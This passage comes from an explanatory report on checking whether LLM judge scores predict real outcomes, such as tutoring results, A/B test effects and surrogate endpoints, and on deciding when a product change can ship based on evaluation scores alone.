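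People's ratings of research ideas can also change once someone has tried the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up an experiment in which experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

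Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their initial advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. A judge that agreed perfectly with the first ratings would have favoured the model's ideas. The later ratings were still opinions, but the reviewers could see the results of the experiments. There were few projects, so the change in the gap between the two groups is clearer than their final ranking.

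### Forecasting product tests from past tests

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built to predict the results of A/B tests of its AI assistant before any user sees the new version. Each version of the assistant replies at a chosen point in each of 4,832 stored conversations. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours, and the system averages these estimates for each version. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests then converts the difference between two versions' averages into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

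The researchers fixed the formula and then examined 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of the system's predictions that were right with the share of real effects it found. The full system reached 81%, compared with 34% for the average estimates without the formula. Those raw estimates had the wrong direction 31 times, and the full system never did. The raw estimates had reached 76% on an earlier set of experiments, some of which had helped to build the system. Even a score trained on user behavior can therefore become misleading when the product changes.

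Li, Nath and colleagues work for Meta and chose their method of analysis after the results were in, although the predictions were made before each experiment. Engagement is also a questionable goal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI was more engaging but had no detectable benefit for people's emotional health.

### Why some predictions fail

Models can forecast poorly even when asked directly about an outcome. Squoosh asked its judge which page would win, and the judge did poorly. It received only two screenshots, with no information about who the visitors were or what they had come for. Vivalt's models received a full plan of each study, and their forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer. In the machine learning experiments, the three strongest models did worse when they received only a description of the idea without the changed code. None of these studies had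 the same model both rate two versions for quality and forecast their effects, so it is unknown whether asking for a forecast instead of a rating improves predictions by itself.

Small effects are also hard to predict. If the true difference between two pages is half the standard error of the test, the better page will come out ahead only 69% of the time, so even someone who knew which page was better would often fail to predict the result. If the difference is two standard errors, the better page will come out ahead 98% of the time. Bansal and colleagues' models got the direction right more often when the researchers excluded the smallest changes, and Meta's system did best when the two versions used models of different capability. Noise can't fully explain Squoosh's result, though, because the judge did no better on the statistically significant tests.

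The high correlations in social science may partly reflect the variety of the experiments. A forecaster can do well across dozens of topics by knowing which attitudes are easy to shift. Choosing between two similar messages on the same topic takes more detailed knowledge. The megastudies are closer to this kind of comparison, which may be why GPT-4's correlations were lower there.

Reported accuracy also depends on how often each possible answer is correct. If most published field experiments find the effect their designers expected, a model could approach 78% accuracy by always predicting the expected effect. In the agency's library, the new page won 76% of the time. But Dooskin cites figures from Google and Bing showing that only 10% to 20% of expert-designed changes improve the main measure. A judge that learned from published success stories to favour new pages would approve far too many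 changes at either company.

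## How can one judge be checked and calibrated against outcomes?

The calculation in a criterion-validity study is easy, but mistakes in collecting the data can make a useless judge look good or a useful one look bad. For instance, in the matchmaking study by Chen, Liu and colleagues, some conversations may have been included in the sample because they ended in a sale.

Suppose a company uses a judge to score conversations between pupils and its AI tutor, and wants to know whether higher scores mean more learning.

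### Choosing the outcome and when to measure it

The company needs to check the judge against an outcome that isn't another opinion. Some researchers use "criterion validity" to mean agreement with people. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds judges from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, and in four of its five main tests the criterion was a human rating. From a result like that, the company would learn whether people liked the conversations.

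It also matters when the company tests the pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A person approved or edited every message LearnLM wrote.

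| Share of pupils who got it right | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question on the topic, including the repeat | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors improved results more than hints did, by 26 percentage points on the repeated question but by less than five on the next topic. A company that used the repeated question as its outcome would mostly learn which conversations help pupils correct an answer they have just discussed. It would also have little to predict, since over 90% of tutored pupils got that question right. The next topic is a better test of learning, although it doesn't show what pupils remember months later. Adak and colleagues warn against treating immediate tests, delayed tests and tests on new material as interchangeable.

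The company should name one main outcome before looking at any results. If it tries several and reports the one that fits the judge best, it will probably report a lucky result.

### Sampling and scoring the conversations

The sample should be a random selection of all the conversations that pupils started, including those they abandoned. When few pupils pass the later test, it is tempting to pick equal numbers of passes and failures, but this inflates the correlation. Suppose the judge's average score is $d$ standard deviations higher for pupils who pass than for those who fail, and a share $p$ of the sample passes. The correlation between score and result is then

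$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

With $d = 0.6$ and a pass rate of 5%, the correlation is 0.13. In a sample with equal numbers of passes and failures it is 0.29, although the judge is no better. An analyst who knows the real pass rate can correct for this by weighting the cases.

The judge should score the conversations without seeing the test results or the tutor's name, and the company should finalise the prompt and rubric before anyone compares scores with results. The company also has to decide how much of each conversation to include, because a pupil's closing message, such as "I got them all right", can reveal much of the result. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, found that models could predict well whether a whole tutoring dialogue would succeed, but that predicting the pupil's success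 turn by turn was much harder. A judge that reads the whole conversation may be recognising pupils who already understand the topic, which is useful for forecasting their results but not for choosing between tutors. To test whether the judge recognises good teaching, the company could have it score only the tutor's early messages.

### Simple baselines and the pupil's starting point

A judge is worth using only if it predicts the outcome better than a cheaper measure, such as the length of the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that surface features alone can reproduce many human votes, so a judge's success could easily come from those features. In *AutoMetrics*, an ordinary GPT-4o mini judge had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07 with whether programmers accepted a code suggestion, while the best existing automatic metric reached 0.14.

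The partial correlation shows what the judge adds. It is the correlation that remains between the judge's score $J$ and the outcome $Y$ after removing whatever length $L$ predicts in each:

$$r_{JY\cdot L} = \frac{r_{JY} - r_{JL}\,r_{LY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{JL}^2)(1-r_{LY}^2)}}$$

If the judge's scores and length each correlate 0.30 with learning, and 0.80 with each other, the partial correlation between the scores and learning, controlling for length, is 0.06 / 0.57, or about 0.10. Length could then account for most of the judge's correlation with learning.

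The company also has to allow for what pupils knew at the start. Pupils with low scores on a first test tend to gain more by the second, partly because some of them were just unlucky the first time. A judge that gives high marks when there are many mistakes to explain would therefore seem to predict gains. The usual remedy is a regression that includes the earlier score:

$$\text{later score} = a + b \times \text{earlier score} + c \times J + \text{error}$$

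A positive $c$ means that, among pupils who started at the same level, those whose conversations scored higher did better later.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used an adjustment of this kind to compare tutors. Each of 2,383 students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. They took a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after. The researchers randomized the order of the two test versions so that an easier second test wouldn't look like learning. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (interval 4.1 to 8.2), and its effect was statistically equivalent to that of human tutoring.

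Experts separately compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. Some models that did poorly still produced gains equivalent to those of human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies made up for weaker teaching by keeping students active. Students took the second test straight after the session, so the better lesson plans could have had later benefits that it did not measure. The researchers have released anonymised data that others could use to test a model judge.

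If the company changes the rubric or its weights after seeing the results, it needs new data to test the change. Each pupil's conversations should all go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the analysis can appear to succeed on new conversations because it has already used the same pupil's results.

### How many conversations are needed

The sample size depends on how strong a correlation the company wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true correlation $r$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases is approximately

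$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

| True correlation | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

Expert ratings of lessons and therapy have mostly correlated below 0.2 with results, so a study of a tutoring judge should plan for hundreds of conversations. Showing that a judge predicts learning beyond what length already predicts takes even more. The judge in the example above has a correlation of 0.30 with learning, which a study of 85 conversations would usually detect, but detecting its partial correlation after controlling for length takes more than 700. The matchmaking study had 60 conversations, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.35, but it would have missed a true correlation of 0.2 about two-thirds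 of the time.

Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate the true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of 85 conversations has only about a 15% chance of a significant result, and its estimate has to be at least 0.21, more than twice the true value, to be significant. A company that tries many rubrics on small samples and keeps the significant ones will therefore find later that they predict outcomes less well than they first appeared to.

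These numbers apply only if the conversations are independent. Ten conversations with one pupil, or a hundred with pupils in the same class, provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations.

### Logs and randomised replies

Even a large study of logged conversations that takes all these precautions can't show that acting on the judge's assessments would help anyone. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan found that successful dialogues were those in which tutors actively supported the student's reasoning. The support may have caused the success, or tutors may have found it easier to support students who were already cooperating.

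*StudentBench* provides both experimental and correlational evidence. The researchers randomly assigned students to tutoring or videos, so tutoring caused the difference in scores. In the AI maths sessions, students tended to send more messages when replies were faster. Those who sent more messages tended to do more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice tended to gain more. These links were not statistically significant in the verbal sessions. Reply speed was not randomised, and keen students may write short messages that a model can answer quickly. If so, speeding up the model would help less than the pattern suggests.

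The company can get stronger evidence by randomising which reply a pupil receives. The tutor drafts two replies, the judge scores both, and a coin flip decides which one to send. On average, the pupils who get the higher-scoring reply are then as able, motivated and well rested as the others. If they do better later, the higher-scoring replies caused the improvement.

This takes a large sample because one reply among many has a small effect. Even for whole sessions, the LearnLM trial's estimate of the difference between its two kinds of tutor was imprecise, at 5.5 points on the next topic with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% probability would take about 1,200 sessions in each group.

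Repeated small trials can build up outcome data while the product keeps changing. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports teacher-led trials in which Medly, an AI tutor for British school exams, produced better short-term results in science than normal revision. Medly paid for the evaluation, some pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short, so the trials need repeating. Randomisation doesn't prevent dropouts from biasing the results. If the less effective reply makes more of the struggling pupils leave, the results of those who remain will make it look better than it is.

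### Causal Judge Evaluation

Even with evidence that its judge predicts learning, the company can't test every pupil after every conversation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes collecting an expensive measurement, called an oracle label, for each item in a small sample and using these labels to correct the judge's scores on everything else. An oracle label could be an expert's assessment or a business result. For the tutoring company, it would be a pupil's later test score.

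The method first fits a monotone map, which converts each judge score into an expected oracle label so that a higher score never gives a lower expected label. Where the data break this rule, the method averages the labels across neighbouring scores. In this example, each score has the same number of labels.

| Judge's score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average oracle label | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
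| Value in the monotone map | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A more flexible version first combines the judge's score with the answer's length, so it can correct for a judge that scores long answers too high.

The next step is to estimate how good each system is on average. The new system answers all $n$ prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the map $f$ converts the scores. The estimate then adds a correction from the $m$ answers that have oracle labels:

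$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \left(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\right)$$

$S_i$ is the judge's score, $Y_i$ is the oracle label, and $f^{(-i)}$ is a map fitted without answer $i$ or the other answers in its group. If the map predicts an average of 0.72 but the oracle labels average 0.02 below its predictions, the estimate is 0.70.

The map is fitted to only a few labels, so the interval around this estimate has to allow for errors in the map. Landesberg and Narayan therefore resample the prompts 2,000 times, refit the map each time and use the spread of the results to set the interval.

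The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Five systems answered every prompt: a Llama model, the same model again, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and one that deliberately gave bad answers. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano. With oracle labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

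The intervals improved much more than the rankings did. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but in 50 runs, the intervals based on raw judge scores never contained it. The judge's bias typically put the raw estimates off by 0.08, while the interval around an average of 5,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 extends only about 0.006 either way. Intervals that used the map but treated it as exact contained the true value 15% to 52% of the time. With the resampling method, they contained it about 95% of the time.

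The 99% is less impressive than it sounds. Across all the sample sizes and amounts of labelling, the best version of the method averaged 94%, and the uncorrected judge scored 91%. Five systems make ten pairs, four of which include the deliberately bad system. A method that identified the bad system and guessed on the other six pairs would get 70% on average.

For judges that only pass or fail answers, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a simpler correction. Let the judge pass a share $p$ of all answers, a share $t$ of the good ones, and fail a share $s$ of the bad ones. The real share of good answers is

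$$\theta = \frac{p + s - 1}{t + s - 1}$$

If the judge passes 60% of answers, with $t = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$, only half the answers are good. Landesberg and Narayan compared their correction with the simpler one on votes between pairs of answers. The typical error was 0.004 for theirs and 0.061 for the simpler one, which ignores whether an answer passed narrowly or clearly. But theirs was off by 0.14 when the labelled sample had a very different share of wins from the test data, while the simpler one was almost unaffected.

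### Checking the map on a new system

A map learned on one system can fail on another even if the prompts stay the same. For example, a new tutor might flatter pupils more, and the judge might give the flattery high scores even though it teaches nothing. Landesberg and Narayan suggest collecting 50 to 200 oracle labels for each new system and testing whether the average gap between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the company should refit the map or stop reporting absolute scores for that system.

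Three of the four new systems passed this audit. The fourth, which was deliberately bad, failed because the map overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini also failed when it judged its own code.

Passing the audit gives only modest reassurance. If the gaps between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels can reliably detect an average error of about 0.06, and competing systems may differ by less than that. A map that predicts too high for weak pupils' conversations and too low for strong pupils' could also have an average gap of zero, because the errors cancel out.

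Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found that calibration maps often fail to carry over to new tasks. They tested 13 judges on eight tasks, including maths, summaries and code. Maps fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another, while a simple rescaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers. The difference between two tasks in how often answers were correct was a poor guide to which maps would fail.

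### GPT-5 as the oracle

In the main test of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan used another model judge, GPT-5, as the oracle. It scored every answer from 0 to 100, and they treated those scores as the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model and a few GPT-5 scores can reproduce GPT-5's ranking of the systems, but not whether people were better off with the systems GPT-5 scored higher. If the two models share a bias, the calibration will preserve it. The programming test used automatic tests as the oracle, which is closer to an outcome. Calibration reduced the error in that test by 32% to 84% for systems that passed the audit, once at least 10% of answers had labels.

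The mathematics works for any oracle, including a pupil's test result, but real outcomes are harder to use, partly because they are noisier. A pass or fail can have a standard deviation of 0.5 even after accounting for the judge's score, compared with the 0.2 assumed above. An audit of 100 pupils would then reliably detect only errors of about 14 percentage points or more, and matching the earlier precision would take over 600 pupils.

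GPT-5 can also score any answer within seconds, but an outcome exists only if somebody received the answer and acted on it. To audit a new tutor, the company has to let some pupils use it and wait for their results. It should assign those pupils at random, because volunteers may differ from the pupils whose results produced the map.

An analyst could in principle avoid the wait by reusing old conversations and giving more weight to logged answers that a new system would have been likely to write. Landesberg and Narayan tried this, but even with stabilised weights they ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The old system rarely wrote the kind of answer that the new systems typically did, and the estimates of each answer's likelihood were unreliable.

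### Choosing the best of several answers

A calibrated judge can estimate a system's average quality well and still be poor at choosing between answers to the same question. Many products rely on that choice when they generate several answers, score each one and show the user the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose an AI tutor drafts four replies to a pupil on an easy topic and four to a pupil on a hard one. The table gives each reply's real chance of enabling the pupil to solve the next problem and its scores from two judges.

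| Topic and reply | Chance of solving the next problem | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 90% | 8 | 6 |
| Easy, second | 80% | 9 | 5 |
| Easy, third | 80% | 7 | 5 |
| Easy, fourth | 70% | 8 | 4 |
| Hard, first | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Hard, second | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Hard, third | 40% | 3 | 5 |
| Hard, fourth | 30% | 4 | 4 |

Across all eight replies, Judge A's scores correlate 0.89 with the real chances, and Judge B's only 0.33. But Judge B picks the best reply both times, while Judge A picks the second reply both times, with chances of 80% and 40%, the same average as choosing at random. Judge A's scores only reflect that one topic is easier, which doesn't help choose among the four replies to a pupil because they are all about the same topic.

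In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's existing quality labels. The correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts, which Landesberg measured by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and labels.

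He measured the usefulness of the judge's choices by the share of the possible gain they captured:

$$\text{gain captured} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

The judge captured 21%. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The overall correlation combines agreement about prompts with agreement about answers:

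$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_J B_Y} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_J W_Y}$$

$B$ and $W$ are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge ($J$) and the labels ($Y$). Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The second term is therefore 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers.

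Ties made it harder to choose between answers, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers, both judges tested did worse when they compared every pair than when they scored each answer separately.

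Other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, showed the same gap between the two correlations.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A monotone map can't repair a weak correlation within prompts, because it never puts a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. When Landesberg calibrated these five judges with such a map, their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the gain captured hardly changed.

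The choice of test answers can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the gain captured rose to 67%, but the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A company should therefore validate its judge on the kind of answers the judge will compare in practice.

Landesberg acknowledges that the quality labels in the main test are themselves proxies for real quality. He found a similar result on maths problems with objectively right or wrong answers, where the judge captured 30% of the possible gain. A company running a real tutor can't calculate the captured gain directly, because each pupil receives only one of the four replies and the results of the other three are unknown. But it can randomly assign some pupils to get the judge's choice and others to get a reply picked at random. The difference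 in their later results shows how much the judge's choices help, and is the numerator of the formula.

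## When does a higher judge score mean that a change will help?

A judge that predicts which conversations go well may still fail to predict which product changes will help users. Suppose a company rewrites the instructions for its AI tutor. A judge can score the old and new versions on stored questions within an hour, while an experiment with pupils takes weeks, so the company would like to release the new version whenever the score rises. Medical researchers are similarly tempted to evaluate treatments by scans or heart traces, which are available years before they can compare death rates. They call such a measure a surrogate endpoint.

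### Drugs that improved a surrogate and harmed patients

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden deaths. In a large American trial, patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with drugs were randomly assigned to take a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs improved the surrogate, which was the number of extra beats, but more of the patients taking them died. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the researchers also stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, partly because too many patients died in the first two weeks.

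In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions that a surrogate should meet:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs presumably failed it by doing harm that counting extra heartbeats could not detect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) mentions a milder failure, in which smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly through social skills that test scores don't measure. The scores would then understate the benefit.

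Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. For example, a company might change its tutor to explain things more clearly, but the new version might also give away more answers.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who get a clear explanation | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Pass rate after a clear explanation | 60% | 50% |
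| Pass rate after an unclear explanation | 40% | 30% |
| Pupils who pass | 50 | 44 |

A judge of clarity would look excellent on either version, since pupils who get clear explanations pass more often. It would also correctly rate the new version as clearer. But six fewer pupils per hundred would pass if the company released it.

The paradox can occur even if only clarity changes. Suppose a new version gives clear explanations to 30 strong pupils who would have passed anyway, and stops giving them to 10 weaker pupils who needed them to pass. Although no explanation harms anyone, there are now 20 more clear explanations and 10 fewer passes.

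### Four levels of validity

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this medical research to AI products. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a team can release a change based on the judge's score without running an A/B test. He distinguishes four levels at which a judge can be valid.

| Level | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A judge's and a person's verdicts on the same reply | The judge and teachers agree about most explanations |
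| System | Two rankings of different models | The judge and human voters rank six chatbots alike |
| User | The score and the outcome for the same person in one experiment | Prentice's conditions hold for pupils' scores and test results |
| Change | A change's effects on the average score and the average outcome, over many experiments | Changes that raise the score more also raise the pass rate more |

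Most validation studies cover the first two levels, but a decision to release a change depends on the last. Schultzberg calls validity at that level "trial-level surrogacy", a term from medicine, where each clinical trial is one point on the graph.

He proves that validity for users and validity across changes can each hold without the other. His first proof amounts to an example with four equally common kinds of change.

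| Change | Effect on the score | Value of each extra point to the user | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each experiment, the change affects users only through the score, so all of Prentice's conditions hold. But a rise of one point is as likely to hurt users as to help them, and so is a rise of two. An analyst who studied only changes A and C would find a consistent benefit and have no warning that B and D hurt users.

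In the second proof, every change raises the average outcome by exactly as much as the average score. Individual scores and outcomes also vary randomly and independently of each other, so among users of the same version, those with higher scores do no better. Prentice's fourth condition fails because knowing a user's version still helps to predict the outcome once the score is known. The team could still safely use the average score to choose between versions. So a weak correlation between individual conversations' scores and sales, like the one on the matchmaking platform, doesn't prove that a judge is useless for making that choice.

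### Noise in the record of past changes

To learn whether a change's effect on the judge score predicts its effect on the outcome, a team needs a record of past changes with both effects measured. Both measurements are noisy because the judge scores a limited number of tasks and each A/B test has a limited number of users.

Schultzberg's example is a customer support agent. The judge decides whether its replies resolve each customer's problem, and the outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for a week without help from a person. Across past changes, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability of the measured effects is 4 / 5 = 0.8. For the outcome, the true effects and the noise each have a variance of 0.09, which gives a reliability of 0.5. If the true squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, the team will observe about

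$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

A team that took the squared correlation of 0.24 at face value might abandon a useful judge. The team can correct for noise by subtracting it from the variances. Independent noise doesn't change the squared covariance between the effects, which is 0.216. Dividing this by the product of the observed variances gives 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, while dividing it by the product of the variances without noise gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

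The correction works on average but is imprecise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5, and noise as large as the real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53. In a single simulation, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17.

The correction can also make a judge look far too good if the errors in the two measurements are related. This can happen when the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test uses to measure the outcome. If one group includes more easy customers by chance, both its score and its outcome will be higher. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, Schultzberg's corrected estimate was 0.98, while the true value was 0.6.

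Companies have the same problem with ordinary product metrics. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It explains that the measured effects on two related metrics will still correlate strongly after an analyst randomly reshuffles who was in which group, which removes any true effects. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random, then take the effect on the surrogate from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other.

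### Changes of the same kind

Past changes are useful evidence only if the next one resembles them. Schultzberg shows that combining different kinds of changes can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. For example, small edits to the instructions might lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while new models raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on the score and the outcome each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the two kinds are equally common, the combined data have a covariance of 9 and variances of 10, so the squared correlation is 81 / 100 = 0.81. The score can distinguish new models from edits, but it can't help choose between two edits or two new models.

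The kind of change mattered in Meta's tests of its AI assistant. The raw engagement score predicted the wrong direction 31 times, always in comparisons between models of different capability. It never did so in the 78 comparisons between models of the same capability level, although it missed some effects and flagged others that the A/B tests did not confirm. The full calibrated system avoided the 31 errors largely because its formula included the difference in capability. Li and colleagues also compared this system with five other evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons, the calibrated system had an F1 of 72%, compared with 47% for the best of the five.

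### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

With an estimate of the relationship, a team can calculate how likely a change is to fail, given its effect on the judge's score. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. If a change raises the score by $x$, its predicted effect on the outcome is

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + b\,(x - \mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, and $b$ is the slope between them, reduced to allow for noise in the new score. The probability that the change does not help is then

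$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance that remains around the prediction and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The team ships the change without a test if this probability is at most 10%, kills it if the probability of helping is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test. For the support agent, $\mu_S$ is 0.5, $\mu_Y$ is 0.05, $b$ is 0.093 and $v$ is 0.047.

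| Change in the judge's score | Predicted effect on problems resolved | Probability that it does not help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |
| +1 point | +0.10 points | 33% | Test |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |

The team would ship changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and kill those that lower it by at least 3.02. It would ship 14% of all changes and kill 6%, leaving the other 80% undecided even though the assumed relationship is strong. Halving the standard error of the judge's score would lower the threshold for shipping to 2.36 points.

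The team has to estimate these numbers from its own records. Schultzberg simulated a stricter rule meant to keep harmful or useless changes to 5% of those shipped. The rule exceeded that limit in 20% of simulations when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. Uneven quality within a class is a greater risk. When a fifth of the changes followed a weaker relationship that the team could not identify, 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%.

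Using the rule also means the team no longer runs A/B tests on changes with large score gains, so it would not notice if such gains stopped helping users. This could happen if developers learned to write changes that raise the judge's score without helping users. Schultzberg simulated the problem by making true score gains above 2 points progressively less useful. The share of shipped changes that didn't help rose to 31%, or about six out of 19 in each period. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

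His solution is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise ship untested. When the team tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four periods. The sample should be random because developers might otherwise choose the changes they trust most. The tests need not delay a release, since the team can keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison.

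### Unequal errors on the old and new versions

A judge's mistakes do little harm if they are equally common on both versions, because they shrink every difference by the same proportion. But they can reverse the result if the judge is more accurate on one version. Suppose the share of good answers rises from 60% to 62%. The judge passes 90% of good answers from either version, but it passes 20% of bad answers from the old version and only 10% from the new one. The share of answers it passes then falls from 62% to 59.6%, even though the new version is better.

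| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that pass | 60% × 0.9 = 54.0% | 62% × 0.9 = 55.8% |
| Bad answers that pass | 40% × 0.2 = 8.0% | 38% × 0.1 = 3.8% |
| Measured pass rate | 62.0% | 59.6% |

The new version is better, but its measured pass rate is 2.4 points lower. Perhaps the old version's bad answers were more polished, so the judge wrongly passed a larger share of them. If the judge had wrongly passed 20% of bad answers from both versions, the measured rate would have risen by 1.4 points. That is the true gain of 2 points multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the share of good answers the judge passes (0.9) and the share of bad answers it passes (0.2).

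Scoring more answers or subtracting the noise would not help, because this error is systematic. The team needs people to label a sample of answers from each version to estimate the judge's error rates on each. The simple correction for pass-or-fail judges then gives the true pass rates, (0.620 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60% for the old version and (0.596 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 62% for the new. Applying the old version's error rates to both would give 56.6% for the new version and still rank it below the old one. This is another reason to collect fresh oracle labels for each system when calibrating a judge.

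When the improvement is small, even a small difference in the judge's error rates between the two versions matters. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version makes a true gain of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25. If the team knew only that the error rates differed by at most three points, the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Model judges are known to favour their own writing, so changing the model that writes the answers could easily cause such a difference.

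### Upworthy's headlines

Schultzberg tried his method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get without holding back the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

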